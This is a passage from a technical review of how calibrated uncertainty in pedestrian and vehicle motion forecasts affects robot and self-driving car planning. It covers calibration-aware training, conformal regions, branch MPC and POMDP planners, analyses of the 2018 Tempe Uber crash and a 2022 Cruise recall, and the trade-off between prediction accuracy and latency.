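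Trajectron++ probably did badly because many of its predicted regions were in the wrong place. Their size can't be the main problem. At a scaling factor of 1/4, they were only about 1.6 times as large as HAICU's unscaled regions, assuming the scaled forecasts reached eight seconds, as the scores suggest. Yet Trajectron++ scored 0.58, against 0.73 for HAICU. In one example, Trajectron++ does not predict that a car behind will turn right, and no scaling factor could add that missing mode. HAICU gives the turn a rising probability as the car nears the junction.

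### Training for calibration

Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues kept each predictor's design and changed how they trained it. They calculate their loss, which compares $d^2$ with the chi-squared distribution, as follows:

1. For each future moment, calculate $d^2$ for every pedestrian.
2. For a series of thresholds $c_j$, find the share of pedestrians $\hat F(c_j)$ with $d^2$ below the threshold.
3. Compare each share with the correct one, $1-e^{-c_j/2}$, and average the absolute differences.
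4. Add the average distance between predicted and true positions.

For $k$ thresholds and $N$ pedestrians, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{\beta}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left|\hat F(c_j)-\left(1-e^{-c_j/2}\right)\right|+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert\mu_i-x_i\rVert ,$$

where $\beta$, between 1 and 4, sets the weight of calibration. If only 80% of pedestrians have a $d^2$ below 5.99, for example, the share is 0.15 too low at that threshold, and the network can correct it by widening its covariances or by predicting positions better. A plain count would change in jumps and give the network no gradient to follow, so Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues smooth it by replacing each value of $d^2$ with a narrow bell curve.

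For Social-LSTM, the new loss reduced the average calibration error from 0.120 to 0.070. An earlier method, which adds a penalty on $d^2$ to the NLL, raised the error to 0.248 because pushing $d^2$ towards zero favours regions that are too large. However, the new loss checks the share of pedestrians inside their predicted regions only across the whole crowd, so it does little to make the network assign large covariances to the pedestrians who are hard to predict.

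Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues trained four predictors on each of four sets of pedestrian recordings, once with the NLL and once with the new loss. They placed a simulated robot among the recorded pedestrians, in 44 to 108 scenarios per set, and counted how often it reached its goal without colliding or freezing. The new loss improved calibration in 15 of the 16 predictor-dataset pairs. The success rate rose in 10 pairs, fell in 5 and stayed the same in 1. On average, it rose from 83% to 86%, and the collision rate fell from 15% to 13%.

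Ten rises and five falls in success are weak evidence alone, since chance would produce at least that many rises about 15% of the time. The size of the calibration improvement is more informative. Success rose in nine of the ten pairs where calibration error fell by more than 0.035, and was unchanged in the tenth. Success fell in five of the other six pairs. The 0.035 threshold was chosen to fit the results, but displacement error shows no comparable pattern. Success rose in six of the nine pairs where displacement error got worse, and in only three of the six where it improved.

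Four of the pairs show how differently the measures can move. Each cell gives the result with the NLL, then with the new loss.

| Predictor and dataset | Average displacement error | Calibration error | Success | Navigation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSTIGCN, ETH | 1.14 → 3.25 m | 0.157 → 0.060 | 80% → 91% | 5.8 → 12.0 s |
| Social-STGCNN, ETH | 4.08 → 2.37 m | 0.107 → 0.162 | 95% → 93% | 13.5 → 11.6 s |
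| DSTIGCN, HOTEL | 0.23 → 0.27 m | 0.073 → 0.067 | 94% → 91% | 4.3 → 4.5 s |
| Social-STGCNN, UNIV | 0.72 → 0.66 m | 0.132 → 0.056 | 71% → 85% | 16.5 → 16.8 s |

(The paper gives navigation time in half-second steps, but with its path lengths that would put the robot well above its top speed of 3 m/s, so the figures are almost certainly seconds.)

As noted earlier, the new loss made DSTIGCN better calibrated but much less accurate on ETH, yet the robot succeeded more often with it. The share of true positions inside its 3-sigma regions rose from 62% with the NLL to 95%, compared with an expected 99%. But the robot succeeded in only about five more of ETH's 44 scenarios. It also took a longer path, 20.6 m instead of 15.8 m, and its average speed fell from 2.7 to 1.7 m/s. Slowing down that much might help a robot avoid more collisions even if its forecasts were no better calibrated.

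Social-STGCNN on UNIV is better evidence because collisions fell from 29% to 15% with almost no change in navigation time, although accuracy also improved slightly. The robot took longer in 13 of the 16 pairs, though only marginally in some. *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and trajectory optimisation* (2025) similarly found that a planner took slightly more cautious and slower paths when it considered uncertainty than when it used a single predicted trajectory.

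A further complication is how the planner uses the covariances. It limits the collision probability for each pedestrian at each moment to 20%, which it approximates as the probability density at the robot's position multiplied by the collision area. With the paper's settings and equal spread $\sigma$ in both directions, the constraint is

$$d^2\ge-2\ln(2.5\,\sigma^2).$$

For circular regions, the probability limit never requires a distance of more than 0.54 m, and above a sigma of 0.63 m it requires none. A separate rule keeps the robot 0.8 m from every predicted position, so the probability limit has an effect only when the regions are elongated. Otherwise the covariances act through a penalty proportional to $1/d$. Doubling sigma halves $d$ and doubles the penalty, which pushes the robot further away from pedestrians whose forecasts are uncertain.

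The results show that one planner did better when a penalty used better-calibrated covariances, but they are weak evidence on whether calibrated forecasts make a collision limit reliable. Rescaling the NLL-trained covariances by a single factor would have been a useful control. If the robot then did equally well, the benefit would come from larger regions and not from the new training.

### Pedestrians who react to the robot

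In the tests by Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues, the pedestrians follow their recorded paths whatever the robot does. They will walk into a stopped robot that most real people would go around, so the measured collision rates are probably too high. The rates could also be too low, because people's reactions to a robot can make them harder to predict. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) accounts for these reactions by alternating between planning and calibration. It simulates how people would respond to the robot's plan, uses those responses to set the size of the regions, and plans again.

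In *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026) simulated a robot travelling at up to 1 m/s along a crowded corridor, where pedestrians avoided it as they would any other object. They deliberately overstated or understated the uncertainty about the pedestrians' future positions and about the robot's own position. The results below are for the densest crowd.

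| Uncertainty about pedestrians | Uncertainty about the robot's position | Reached the goal | Travel time | Predicted collision risk | Time steps too close to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too large | Too small | 95% | 57 s | 1.59% | 4.1% |
| Too small | Too small | 88% | 47 s | 0.09% | 4.8% |
| Default | Default | 78% | 48 s | not given | 4.2% |
| Too large | Too large | 67% | 47 s | 0.76% | 4.8% |
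| Too small | Too large | 47% | 47 s | 0.04% | 5.3% |

The robot had its highest success rate and moved slowest when only the pedestrian forecasts were underconfident. When its uncertainty about its own position was also too large, it moved faster and its success rate dropped to 67%. Serfling and colleagues attribute this to probability dilution, the flaw in direct collision probabilities described earlier. The fall in predicted risk from 1.59% to 0.76% fits this explanation.

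Another possible cause is how Serfling and colleagues enlarged the robot's position uncertainty. They increased the motion noise that its localization software assumes, which can make the position estimate itself worse, especially in a corridor without landmarks. Success was lower with this setting in both of the denser crowds, whichever pedestrian forecast the planner used.

A robot that reaches its goal has also not necessarily travelled safely. In all four altered settings, the robot spent about 2.3 to 2.5 s within 0.8 m of a person, calculated as travel time multiplied by the share of time steps spent that close. The slow robot was too close for a smaller share of its journey, but for about as long in total. In every setting, the predicted collision risk was well below the observed rate, even when both covariances were too large. Calibrating the forecasts is therefore not enough to calibrate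 the collision risk that a planner calculates from them.

### Regions that contain more and cover less

If regions are larger than they need to be, better calibration may help a robot get through a crowd without making it safer. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared methods that adjust conformal regions while the robot moves through a simulated crowd of eight pedestrians. With one method, the regions repeatedly grew without limit, and the robot reached its goal in 20% of runs. With either of two methods that kept the regions bounded, the robot reached its goal in every run but collided in 20% of them, compared with 10% with the oversized regions. If this comparison used only ten trials per setting, as the paper's main comparison did, the difference in collisions is a single run.

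In *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, Li, Guo and Li (2026) improved safety by changing the prediction regions from circles to ellipses. A circle, as used in *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025), has to be large in every direction if errors are large in one. Li and colleagues fit an ellipse to each pedestrian's recent prediction errors and adjust its size according to whether it contained the pedestrian's actual position. They trained robots in the same way except for the regions' shape, and tested each shape in 1,250 simulated runs per type of crowd.

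The average area of the ellipses fell from 0.89 to 0.35 m², yet they contained more of the true positions. When a crowd crossed the robot's path, coverage one step ahead rose from 77% to 81%, short of the 90% target, and collisions fell from 25.5% to 21.4% of runs. Collisions fell by 1.9 percentage points when streams of people merged, and by only 0.8 points when pedestrians walked faster than in training, which is well within the variation between repeated tests.

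These crowds were all unfamiliar. In familiar conditions, the complete system collided in 2.2% of runs and the earlier system with circles in 2.7%, and Li and colleagues see no clear safety advantage. Their robot also spent more of its time close to people, 4.3% compared with 3.1%. Li's group and Guo's group both ran their systems on physical robots, but neither reports success or collision rates from those runs.

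## Deciding whether to wait or to act

A planner also has to decide when to commit to a move. Waiting brings new observations, which usually make the forecast sharper, but it takes time, and sometimes the gap that the vehicle was going to use closes. A moving car also gets closer to any hazard ahead while it waits. At 13.5 m/s, with the earlier reaction time of 0.5 s and braking of 6 m/s², it needs 22 m to stop. If a pedestrian who may step out is 40 m ahead, the car can keep observing at that speed for only 1.3 seconds before it can no longer stop in time.

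### A left turn across an oncoming car

Suppose a self-driving car wants to turn left across the path of an oncoming car, which seems about to turn off into a side street before it reaches the junction. The self-driving car can turn now or watch for one more second. The penalty is 1,000 units for a crash and 1 for waiting a second. If the oncoming car goes straight, waiting also means missing the gap, which adds a penalty of 8. Assume for now that turning in front of a car that goes straight always causes a crash, and that one second is enough to see what the car will do.

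If $p$ is the probability that the oncoming car goes straight, the expected costs are

$$\text{turn now: } 1000p,\qquad \text{wait: } 1+8p .$$

Turning now and waiting have equal expected loss at $p=1/992$, so turning now is right only when the chance that the car goes straight is below about 0.1%. If the true chance is 2%, the expected loss is 20 for turning and 1.16 for waiting. But if the model predicts 0.05%, the planner calculates 0.5 for turning and 1.004 for waiting, so it turns, and the true expected loss is almost 19 units higher than if it had waited. Predicting 2% when the true chance is 0.05% makes the planner wait, which adds about half a unit.

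Many errors in $p$ do no harm here, because the stated probability only has to be on the correct side of the threshold. The planner still waits if the model states 1% or 10% instead of 2%. A large error is easy to find. Among 200 cars that the model gives a 0.05% chance of going straight, probably none would do so if the model were calibrated, but about four would if the true chance were 2%. Distinguishing 0.05% from 0.2% takes several thousand cars.

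The example also values a crash at only 17 minutes of delay, which is far too little. If a crash were valued at a million units, the threshold would be about one in a million, too small to check with an ordinary dataset. A planner that weighted crashes realistically would therefore wait unless something besides the other driver's predicted intention made the turn safe, such as the oncoming car being too far away to arrive before the turn was finished.

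### When a second does not settle it

Watching a car for a second seldom shows for certain what its driver will do. Suppose that 90% of drivers who are about to turn off brake visibly within the second, but so do 2% of those who go straight on. If the chance of going straight was 2% at the start, Bayes' rule gives the chance after the car brakes:

$$P(\text{straight}\mid\text{brakes})=\frac{0.02\times0.02}{0.02\times0.02+0.98\times0.90}\approx0.045\% .$$

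That is below the threshold, so the self-driving car can turn. If the oncoming car does not brake, the chance that it goes straight rises to 17%, and the self-driving car should let it pass. The average loss under this policy is 2.34: 1 for waiting a second, 0.4 for crashes with cars that brake but go straight, and 0.94 for missed gaps. Waiting helps less than it did when it showed for certain what the oncoming car would do, but it is still much better than turning at once.

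To lower the probability that a driver is going straight from 2% to 0.1%, an observation must be about 20 times as likely if the driver is turning off as if they are going straight. Braking is 45 times as likely in this example. But some drivers going straight may brake because they see a car waiting to cross in front of them. If 10% of drivers going straight brake, the probability after braking is 0.23%, more than twice the threshold, and the policy's average cost rises to 3.9. Waiting for evidence therefore requires an estimate of how often the evidence is misleading, as well as a calibrated starting probability.

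### Plans that share a first move

Besides going ahead or stopping, a moving car can make a first move that suits every likely outcome and decide the rest later. For example, a car approaching a merge can slow slightly so that it can still go ahead of another car or drop in behind it. This is called contingency planning, or branch model predictive control when the planner recalculates the plan several times a second.

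Most of them keep the assumption from the first version of the left turn. In an example from *Parallel Branch Model Predictive Control on GPUs* (2025), it is uncertain whether a neighbouring car will yield, and the planner treats that uncertainty as fully resolved from the moment the plan branches. *CoPlanner* (2025) uses the same structure with a diffusion model. It samples several short-term futures and several continuations of each, then picks a plan with a single opening that works across the continuations.

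The planner also has to choose when to branch. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of the field, describes the rule that two branches may separate only once the car can tell which of them applies. That moment depends on the uncertainty the predictor reports. Suppose a driver will brake at 2 m/s² if turning off and keep the same speed if going straight. The two predicted positions are then $t^2$ metres apart after $t$ seconds. If the planner needs them to be four standard deviations (sigma) apart, it must wait 2 s when sigma is 1 m and 1.4 s when sigma is 0.5 m. A predictor that reports 0.5 m when the true sigma is 1 m would therefore make the planner commit 0.6 s too early.

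Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues (2025), in *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC*, also calculate how long the car can afford to wait. Their planner works as follows:

1. A predictor gives six possible trajectories for each nearby road user, each with a probability.
2. For each of these modes, the planner finds a corridor, which is the set of positions that the car can reach without a collision, given its limits on speed and acceleration.
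3. It merges corridors that overlap heavily, keeping only the part that they share, and adds up their probabilities.
4. It estimates how long the car must wait to know which corridor applies, and calculates the latest moment at which the car could still follow any of them.
5. If the car would have to wait too long, the planner looks for a more cautious corridor that leaves more time. If there is none, it branches at the latest feasible moment.

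The planner then solves for all branches together. With $\pi_s$ the probability of branch $s$, $u_{k,s}$ the steering and acceleration command at step $k$, $z_{k,s}$ the car's state and $J$ the cost, it minimises

$$\sum_s \pi_s\sum_k J(z_{k,s},u_{k,s})\quad\text{subject to } u_{k,i}=u_{k,j}\ \text{ for all branches } i,j \text{ and } k\le k_b ,$$

where $k_b$ is the branching time. The constraint makes the commands identical until then. At one simulated intersection, the car needed 1.7 s to be sure enough of the others' intentions, but its preferred corridors allowed only 0.9 s. The planner switched to a more cautious corridor and completed the turn. Without that step, the car failed to cross safely.

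Bouzidi and colleagues also simulated 100 merges among three other vehicles, whose drivers followed a simple reactive model.

| Planner | Merged | Gave up | Collided | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable trajectory only | 87% | 7% | 6% | 6.8 m/s |
| One plan that suits four predicted trajectories | 87% | 13% | 0% | 6.4 m/s |
| Two branches, no limit on waiting | 94% | 6% | 0% | 8.2 m/s |
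| Two branches, with the limit | 96% | 4% | 0% | 8.2 m/s |

Planning for one trajectory caused collisions, and using a single plan for several trajectories made the vehicle give up more often. Branching avoided both problems, and the differences are probably too large to be due to chance. The limit on waiting changed the outcome of only two merges, so the intersection results are better evidence of its effect. Zero collisions in 100 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 3%.

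This planner depends less on the mode probabilities than the left-turn calculation does. It must avoid collisions in every branch, so a branch with a probability of 0.05% restricts the first move as much as one with 50%. However, if there are more corridors than branches, Bouzidi and colleagues keep only the most probable corridors, so an overconfident predictor can still make the planner drop the one that matters. The covariances also do not affect the size of the corridors, which avoid only the mean trajectory of each mode.

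Assuming a single branching time is another simplification, because a pedestrian's intention may become clear sooner than a driver's. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (2026) allows several branching times and divides the possible scenarios further as each source of uncertainty is resolved.

In all these plans, the car can also learn by acting. A driver who edges into a junction soon finds out whether the oncoming car will give way. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) tests a planner that probes in this way in a simulated left turn across dense traffic. The planner had no collisions and one deadlock in 20 runs. In the paper's example, one rival planner became deadlocked and another waited for the oncoming vehicle to pass. Twenty runs are too few to show much about safety, and probing works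 only if the simulated drivers respond as real ones would.

### Planning over beliefs

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a general model of choices like these. It has a state that the planner cannot fully observe, such as another driver's intention, and a set of actions, observations and rewards. The planner keeps a belief $b$, which is a probability for each possible state. Sheng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, give the standard update after action $a$ and observation $o$:

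$$b'(s')=\frac{Z(s',a,o)\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\eta},$$

where $T$ is the probability of moving from state $s$ to $s'$, $Z$ is the probability of observing $o$ in the new state, and $\eta$ makes the new probabilities add up to one. The braking calculation above is an update of this type with two states.

The value of a belief is the best reward that the planner can expect from it:

$$V(b)=\max_a\Big[R(b,a)+\gamma\sum_o P(o\mid b,a)\,V(b_{a,o})\Big].$$

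Here $R$ is the immediate reward, $b_{a,o}$ is the updated belief, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Waiting is treated like any other action. It carries a small immediate penalty and is worthwhile if the beliefs that follow lead to better decisions. The calculation is difficult because the number of possible histories grows quickly. With nine actions and ten possible observations at each step, there are about 66 million histories after four steps.

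Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Vec-QMDP*, avoid most of this calculation by assuming that all uncertainty disappears after the first step. Their planner samples $K=64$ scenarios from the predictor, each with a fixed future for every other road user. It finds the best continuation separately for each scenario and averages the results:

$$Q(b,a)\approx\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[R(s,a)+\gamma V_k(s'_k)\big],$$

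where $V_k$ is the value of continuing from the next state $s'_k$ when the planner knows that scenario $k$ is the true one.

This approximation, called QMDP, tends to overrate waiting. In the left turn where braking is imperfect evidence, it would put the cost of waiting at 1.16, when the true cost is 2.34. It could also delay a decision repeatedly, because at each step it assumes that the next step will resolve the uncertainty. Since it assumes this will happen whatever the car does, it assigns no value to edging forward to find out what another driver will do. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the planner cannot fully account for actions taken to gain information, but they argue that the assumption suits current predictors, which produce a fixed set of trajectories before planning starts.

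A small sample can miss a rare action. If the oncoming car has a 2% chance of going straight, there is a 27% chance that none of 64 random scenarios includes it doing so. At the 0.1% threshold, that chance rises to 94%. The planner of Jin and colleagues therefore samples again after choosing a sequence of actions. This time it picks dangerous intentions more often than their stated probability and gives each a lower weight to compensate. The new sample is less likely to miss rare dangers, but the weights are right only if the predictor's probabilities are.

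On 272 difficult nuPlan scenes with reactive traffic, the planner scored 84.2 out of 100, compared with 83.1 and 82.8 for two slower POMDP planners. With non-reactive traffic, it scored 96.8 for avoiding collisions that were the car's fault, compared with 96.3 for one of those planners. Jin and colleagues suggest that the planner's approximation, which assumes that doubt disappears, therefore preserves safety. But the difference in collision scores is equivalent to about one scene, and the planners also differ in how many futures they can examine, so the comparison does not isolate the approximation's effect. The planner's nine actions are choices of lane and sideways position, and a car-following rule sets the speed, so waiting is not itself an action.

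Sheng and colleagues combine a POMDP with conformal regions. A simulated robot moves on a grid among recorded pedestrians, and its exact position is uncertain. Before each move, a filter removes any action that could lead the robot too close to a pedestrian's conformal region within the next three steps. The filter checks every position the robot might be in, however improbable, so it does not need calibrated probabilities for those positions.

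The target was to keep a safe distance at least 95% of the time. The robot met it in all nine test settings with the conformal regions, in four with a filter that used only the central predictions, and in none without a filter. In the densest crowd, with 200 pedestrians, the share of safe time rose from 89.5% without a filter to 95.1% with the regions, but the average journey grew from 40 to 74 seconds. Most of the delay came from filtering itself, since the filter without regions took 66 seconds. The pedestrians' intentions were not part of the hidden state, so the test shows how much extra caution slows the robot more than it shows the value of waiting to learn.

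### Waiting until a place is safe

Waiting can also help because the other person moves on. In *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction*, Liang, Luo and colleagues (2025) list the time intervals when a robot can safely be in each place. The confidence that a place is safe at a given moment is the share of past prediction errors no larger than the place's distance from the nearest predicted obstacle. If a place is unsafe when the robot would arrive, the planner can delay the robot's departure instead of looking for another route.

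Suppose a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s is predicted to reach a crossing point in 3 seconds, and the radius of the 95% region grows by 0.4 m for each second of forecast. Ignoring the size of the robot and the person, the crossing is unsafe from 2.3 to 4.2 seconds, so a robot that would have arrived at 3 seconds should leave 1.2 seconds later. If an overconfident forecast halved the radius, the unsafe interval would end at 3.5 seconds. The robot would then wait only 0.5 seconds and cross too soon behind the pedestrian, even if the planner handled the timing correctly.

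The version of the method with fixed time intervals plans the whole journey in advance without new observations, so the robot waits for people to pass but learns nothing while it does so. A second version replans as it moves and adjusts the regions to recent errors. Because regions for distant moments can block every path, it accepts a lower confidence further ahead. With $c_{\text{start}}$ and $c_{\text{end}}$ as the confidence now and at the horizon $H$, the level required at time $t$ is

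$$c(t)=c_{\text{end}}+(c_{\text{start}}-c_{\text{end}})\left(1-\frac tH\right).$$

This gives a very weak guarantee for the whole plan. Liang and colleagues bound the total risk by the sum of the risks at each step. If confidence falls from 95% to 70% over ten steps, that sum is 188%, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 100%. The robot's safety therefore depends on replanning while it can still stop or turn. Liang and colleagues illustrate both versions in simulation and show one collision by a planner without adaptive regions, but they report no success or collision rates.

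### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct this timeline of the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

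| Time before impact | Classified as | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Alternately stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
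| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow gradually |

The car travelled at about 44 mph (20 m/s) for most of this time. It had begun to slow slightly for a right turn further on when it hit her at 39 mph.

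According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software predicted each object's path from its earlier positions and a goal based on its class and location. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to continue along that lane. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its earlier positions. It gave unknown objects no goal and treated them as stationary. It also didn't give pedestrians away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing. It could still predict a crossing from their movement if it kept classifying them as pedestrians, but it never classified this woman as a pedestrian.

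The car therefore observed her for more than four seconds without inferring where she was going. Each reclassification erased earlier observations from the belief update. Her successive positions showed her moving across the lanes regardless of how the system classified her, and even a constant-velocity forecast based on them would probably have put her in the car's path.

The emergency rule then suppressed braking for one second if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The human operator could also take over, but got no warning that the second had begun. Uber told investigators that the rule was there because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. After the second, the car would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision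 within those limits. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow gradually rather than brake hard to lessen the impact.

A car that brakes hard for a false alarm may be hit from behind. If a false alarm does 10 units of harm and braking for a real hazard prevents 1,000, the car should brake immediately whenever the hazard has more than about a 1% chance of being real. Suppressing immediate braking makes sense only if nearly all alarms are false or the operator can be relied on. The operator in Tempe was looking down and returned her eyes to the road about one second before impact.

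The effect of suppressing braking for one second depends on how hard the car could have braked. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact when it detected the emergency. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph. But the system limited how quickly braking could increase, so the car would have taken 1.4 s to reach that deceleration and would still have hit her at more than 30 mph. This limit was therefore as important as the suppression.

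Stronger braking might have prevented the crash. Uber had switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming perfect sensors. Its system braked 1.4 s before impact and avoided her in 17 of them, because slowing the car gave her time to get clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph.

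The faults belong to different parts of the system:

- **Perception:** the software kept changing her class and never recognised a pedestrian.
- **Prediction:** it discarded her earlier positions at each change, treated unknown objects as stationary, and had no goal of crossing away from a crosswalk.
- **The emergency rule:** it suppressed braking for a second, gave no warning when it did so, and ruled out hard braking to reduce an impact that it could not avoid.

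The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and inadequate supervision of operators among the contributing factors. It accepted that briefly suppressing a planned action could be technically reasonable in a system under development, but found that designing the system not to brake when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk of testing on public roads.

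Uber changed both the prediction and the braking rule before it resumed testing in December 2018. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk. It no longer suppressed braking, and it braked hard even when braking could only lessen the impact. Uber also let braking build up faster, raising the limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. With the new limit, braking 1.2 s before impact would have cut the speed to a little over 20 mph. Uber kept Volvo's emergency braking on and put two operators in each car.

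In Uber's own simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 s before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than 4 s before impact. Ordinary braking is enough that early, and the emergency rule does not apply. Better perception and prediction could therefore have prevented the crash even with the old rule, but removing the rule alone would not have given the car time to stop. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after these changes, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, and at those speeds a car has more time to check a hazard before it must brake hard.

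### Stopping in the middle of a turn

In the left-turn example, the waiting car is out of danger and loses only time. Once it has started to turn, it may be in another driver's way, and stopping is not necessarily safer than continuing. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), by the robotaxi company Cruise, describes a crash on 3 June 2022. One of Cruise's driverless cars was turning left at a junction while another car approached at about 40 mph in a 25 mph zone, in a lane reserved for buses and right turns. Cruise's software predicted that the other car would turn right, into the driverless car's path, and braked hard to avoid a front-end collision. The other car went straight instead and hit the stopped car's right rear side.

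The car had to choose between two risks. Let $q$ be the probability that the other car turns right, and suppose that continuing causes a crash if it does and stopping causes one if it does not. Stopping is then better only when

$$q\,L_{\text{front}}>(1-q)\,L_{\text{rear}},$$

where the two $L$ values are the costs of the crashes. If a front-end crash is three times as bad, the car should stop when $q$ is above 25%. A few hundred similar turns can show whether a predictor is roughly calibrated at that level, which is much easier than checking a probability of 0.1%. A planner that treats stopping as free would stop at almost any value of $q$.

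Cruise says that the lane reasonably indicated a right turn, but the car's speed was evidence against one. Taking a bend with a radius of 10 m at 40 mph requires a sideways acceleration of 32 m/s², more than three times gravity and far more than ordinary tyres can provide. The driver would first have had to slow to about 20 mph, which takes about 20 m of hard braking. As in Tempe, the software seems to have given too much weight to what vehicles in that lane normally do and too little to how this one was moving, although the filing does not give the car's distance when the software made the prediction.

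The police report found the other driver most at fault. Cruise suspended unprotected left turns (those without a green arrow) and released new software on 6 July. Cruise says this software would have chosen a different path and avoided the crash. The recall covered 80 vehicles. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), the original version of the filing, adds that NHTSA suggested using a recall notice to inform the public.

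Cruise says this was the only such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this kind. With a single event, the true rate could be as high as one in 22,000. The figure also does not show how often a wrong prediction made a car stop mid-turn without being hit. Those stops would be more useful for checking the predictor, because there should be many more of them.

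## Trading accuracy against reaction time

A car keeps moving while it observes and computes. At 20 m/s it covers 2 m every 100 ms, and other road users move as well. A slower predictor may give a sharper forecast, but that forecast starts from older observations and leaves the planner less distance in which to respond.

### Where the time goes

Latency is the time between an event and the system's response to it. Sensing comes first. For example, a lidar that scans ten times a second may take 100 ms to return to the same spot. The software then needs time to detect and track objects, forecast their motion and plan a path. Finally, the steering or brakes need time to respond.

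*A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (He and Shi, 2025) timed the software of a full-size self-driving car running Autoware, an open-source driving system. The timings exclude sensor capture and the response of the steering and brakes.

| Stage | Mean | Part spent passing messages | 99th percentile | Distance at 20 m/s (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing sensor data | 91 ms | 76 ms | 158 ms | 1.8 m |
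| Localization (the car's own position) | 31 ms | 12 ms | 91 ms | 0.6 m |
| Perception | 281 ms | 169 ms | 521 ms | 5.6 m |
| Planning | 119 ms | 112 ms | 267 ms | 2.4 m |
| Total | 522 ms | 369 ms | 1,037 ms | 10.4 m |

He and Shi give no separate figure for prediction. Copying and converting data between programs took 71% of the time, so much of this delay could be removed without losing accuracy. They estimate that letting the programs share memory would cut the mean delay to 290 ms, though they implemented this only for localization. The total of 1,037 ms is the sum of the four stages' 99th percentiles, so the true 99th percentile of the total delay is probably lower, unless the stages tend to run late together.

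Steering adds a further delay. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) estimates this delay at about 270 ms for a remotely driven vehicle by subtracting the other delays from a measured total. If brakes took equally long, a car with Autoware's mean delay would react after about 0.8 s. In the earlier example of stopping within 25 m, that would lower the highest safe speed from 13.5 to 12.1 m/s.

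Many recent driving models are slower still. The language model in *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026) takes 1.10 s per decision. *FactorDrive* (2026), which reasons in several steps, takes a median of 3.42 s, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 68 m. Both times cover only the model's own computation. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested the DriveVA model on a real vehicle with a deadline of 1.2 s. The model's computation took 1.03 s, within the deadline, but preparing the image took another 0.12 s and decoding and publishing the plan took 0.34 s, for a total of 1.5 s.

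Some of this time can be saved with little or no loss of quality. Alpamayo 1, a driving model that writes out its reasoning, originally produced a separate line of reasoning for each candidate trajectory. In *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026) made all the trajectories share one line of reasoning. Together with a second optimisation, this cut latency by 69% while keeping the quality and variety of the trajectories. Developers should look for savings like these before they give up any accuracy.

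### What a slower predictor has to achieve

In the stopping example, a reaction time of 0.5 s and a sigma of 1 m allow 13.5 m/s at a risk of one in 1,000. The margin for forecast error is $k\sigma=3.1$ m. A predictor that takes $\Delta t$ longer uses up $v\,\Delta t$ of road, so it pays for itself only if

$$k(\sigma_{\text{fast}}-\sigma_{\text{slow}})\ge v\,\Delta t .$$

The car travels 1.35 m during an extra 100 ms of delay, so sigma must fall from 1 m to 0.56 m for the car to keep its speed. During an extra 300 ms it travels 4.05 m, which is more than the whole margin, so even with a perfect forecast it would have to slow to 13.2 m/s. A perfect forecast could make up for at most about 230 ms of extra delay.

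| Extra latency | Sigma needed if the fast forecast has 1 m (13.5 m/s) | Sigma needed if the fast forecast has 3 m (11.1 m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 0.78 m | 2.82 m |
| 100 ms | 0.56 m | 2.64 m |
| 200 ms | 0.13 m | 2.28 m |
| 300 ms | impossible | 1.93 m |

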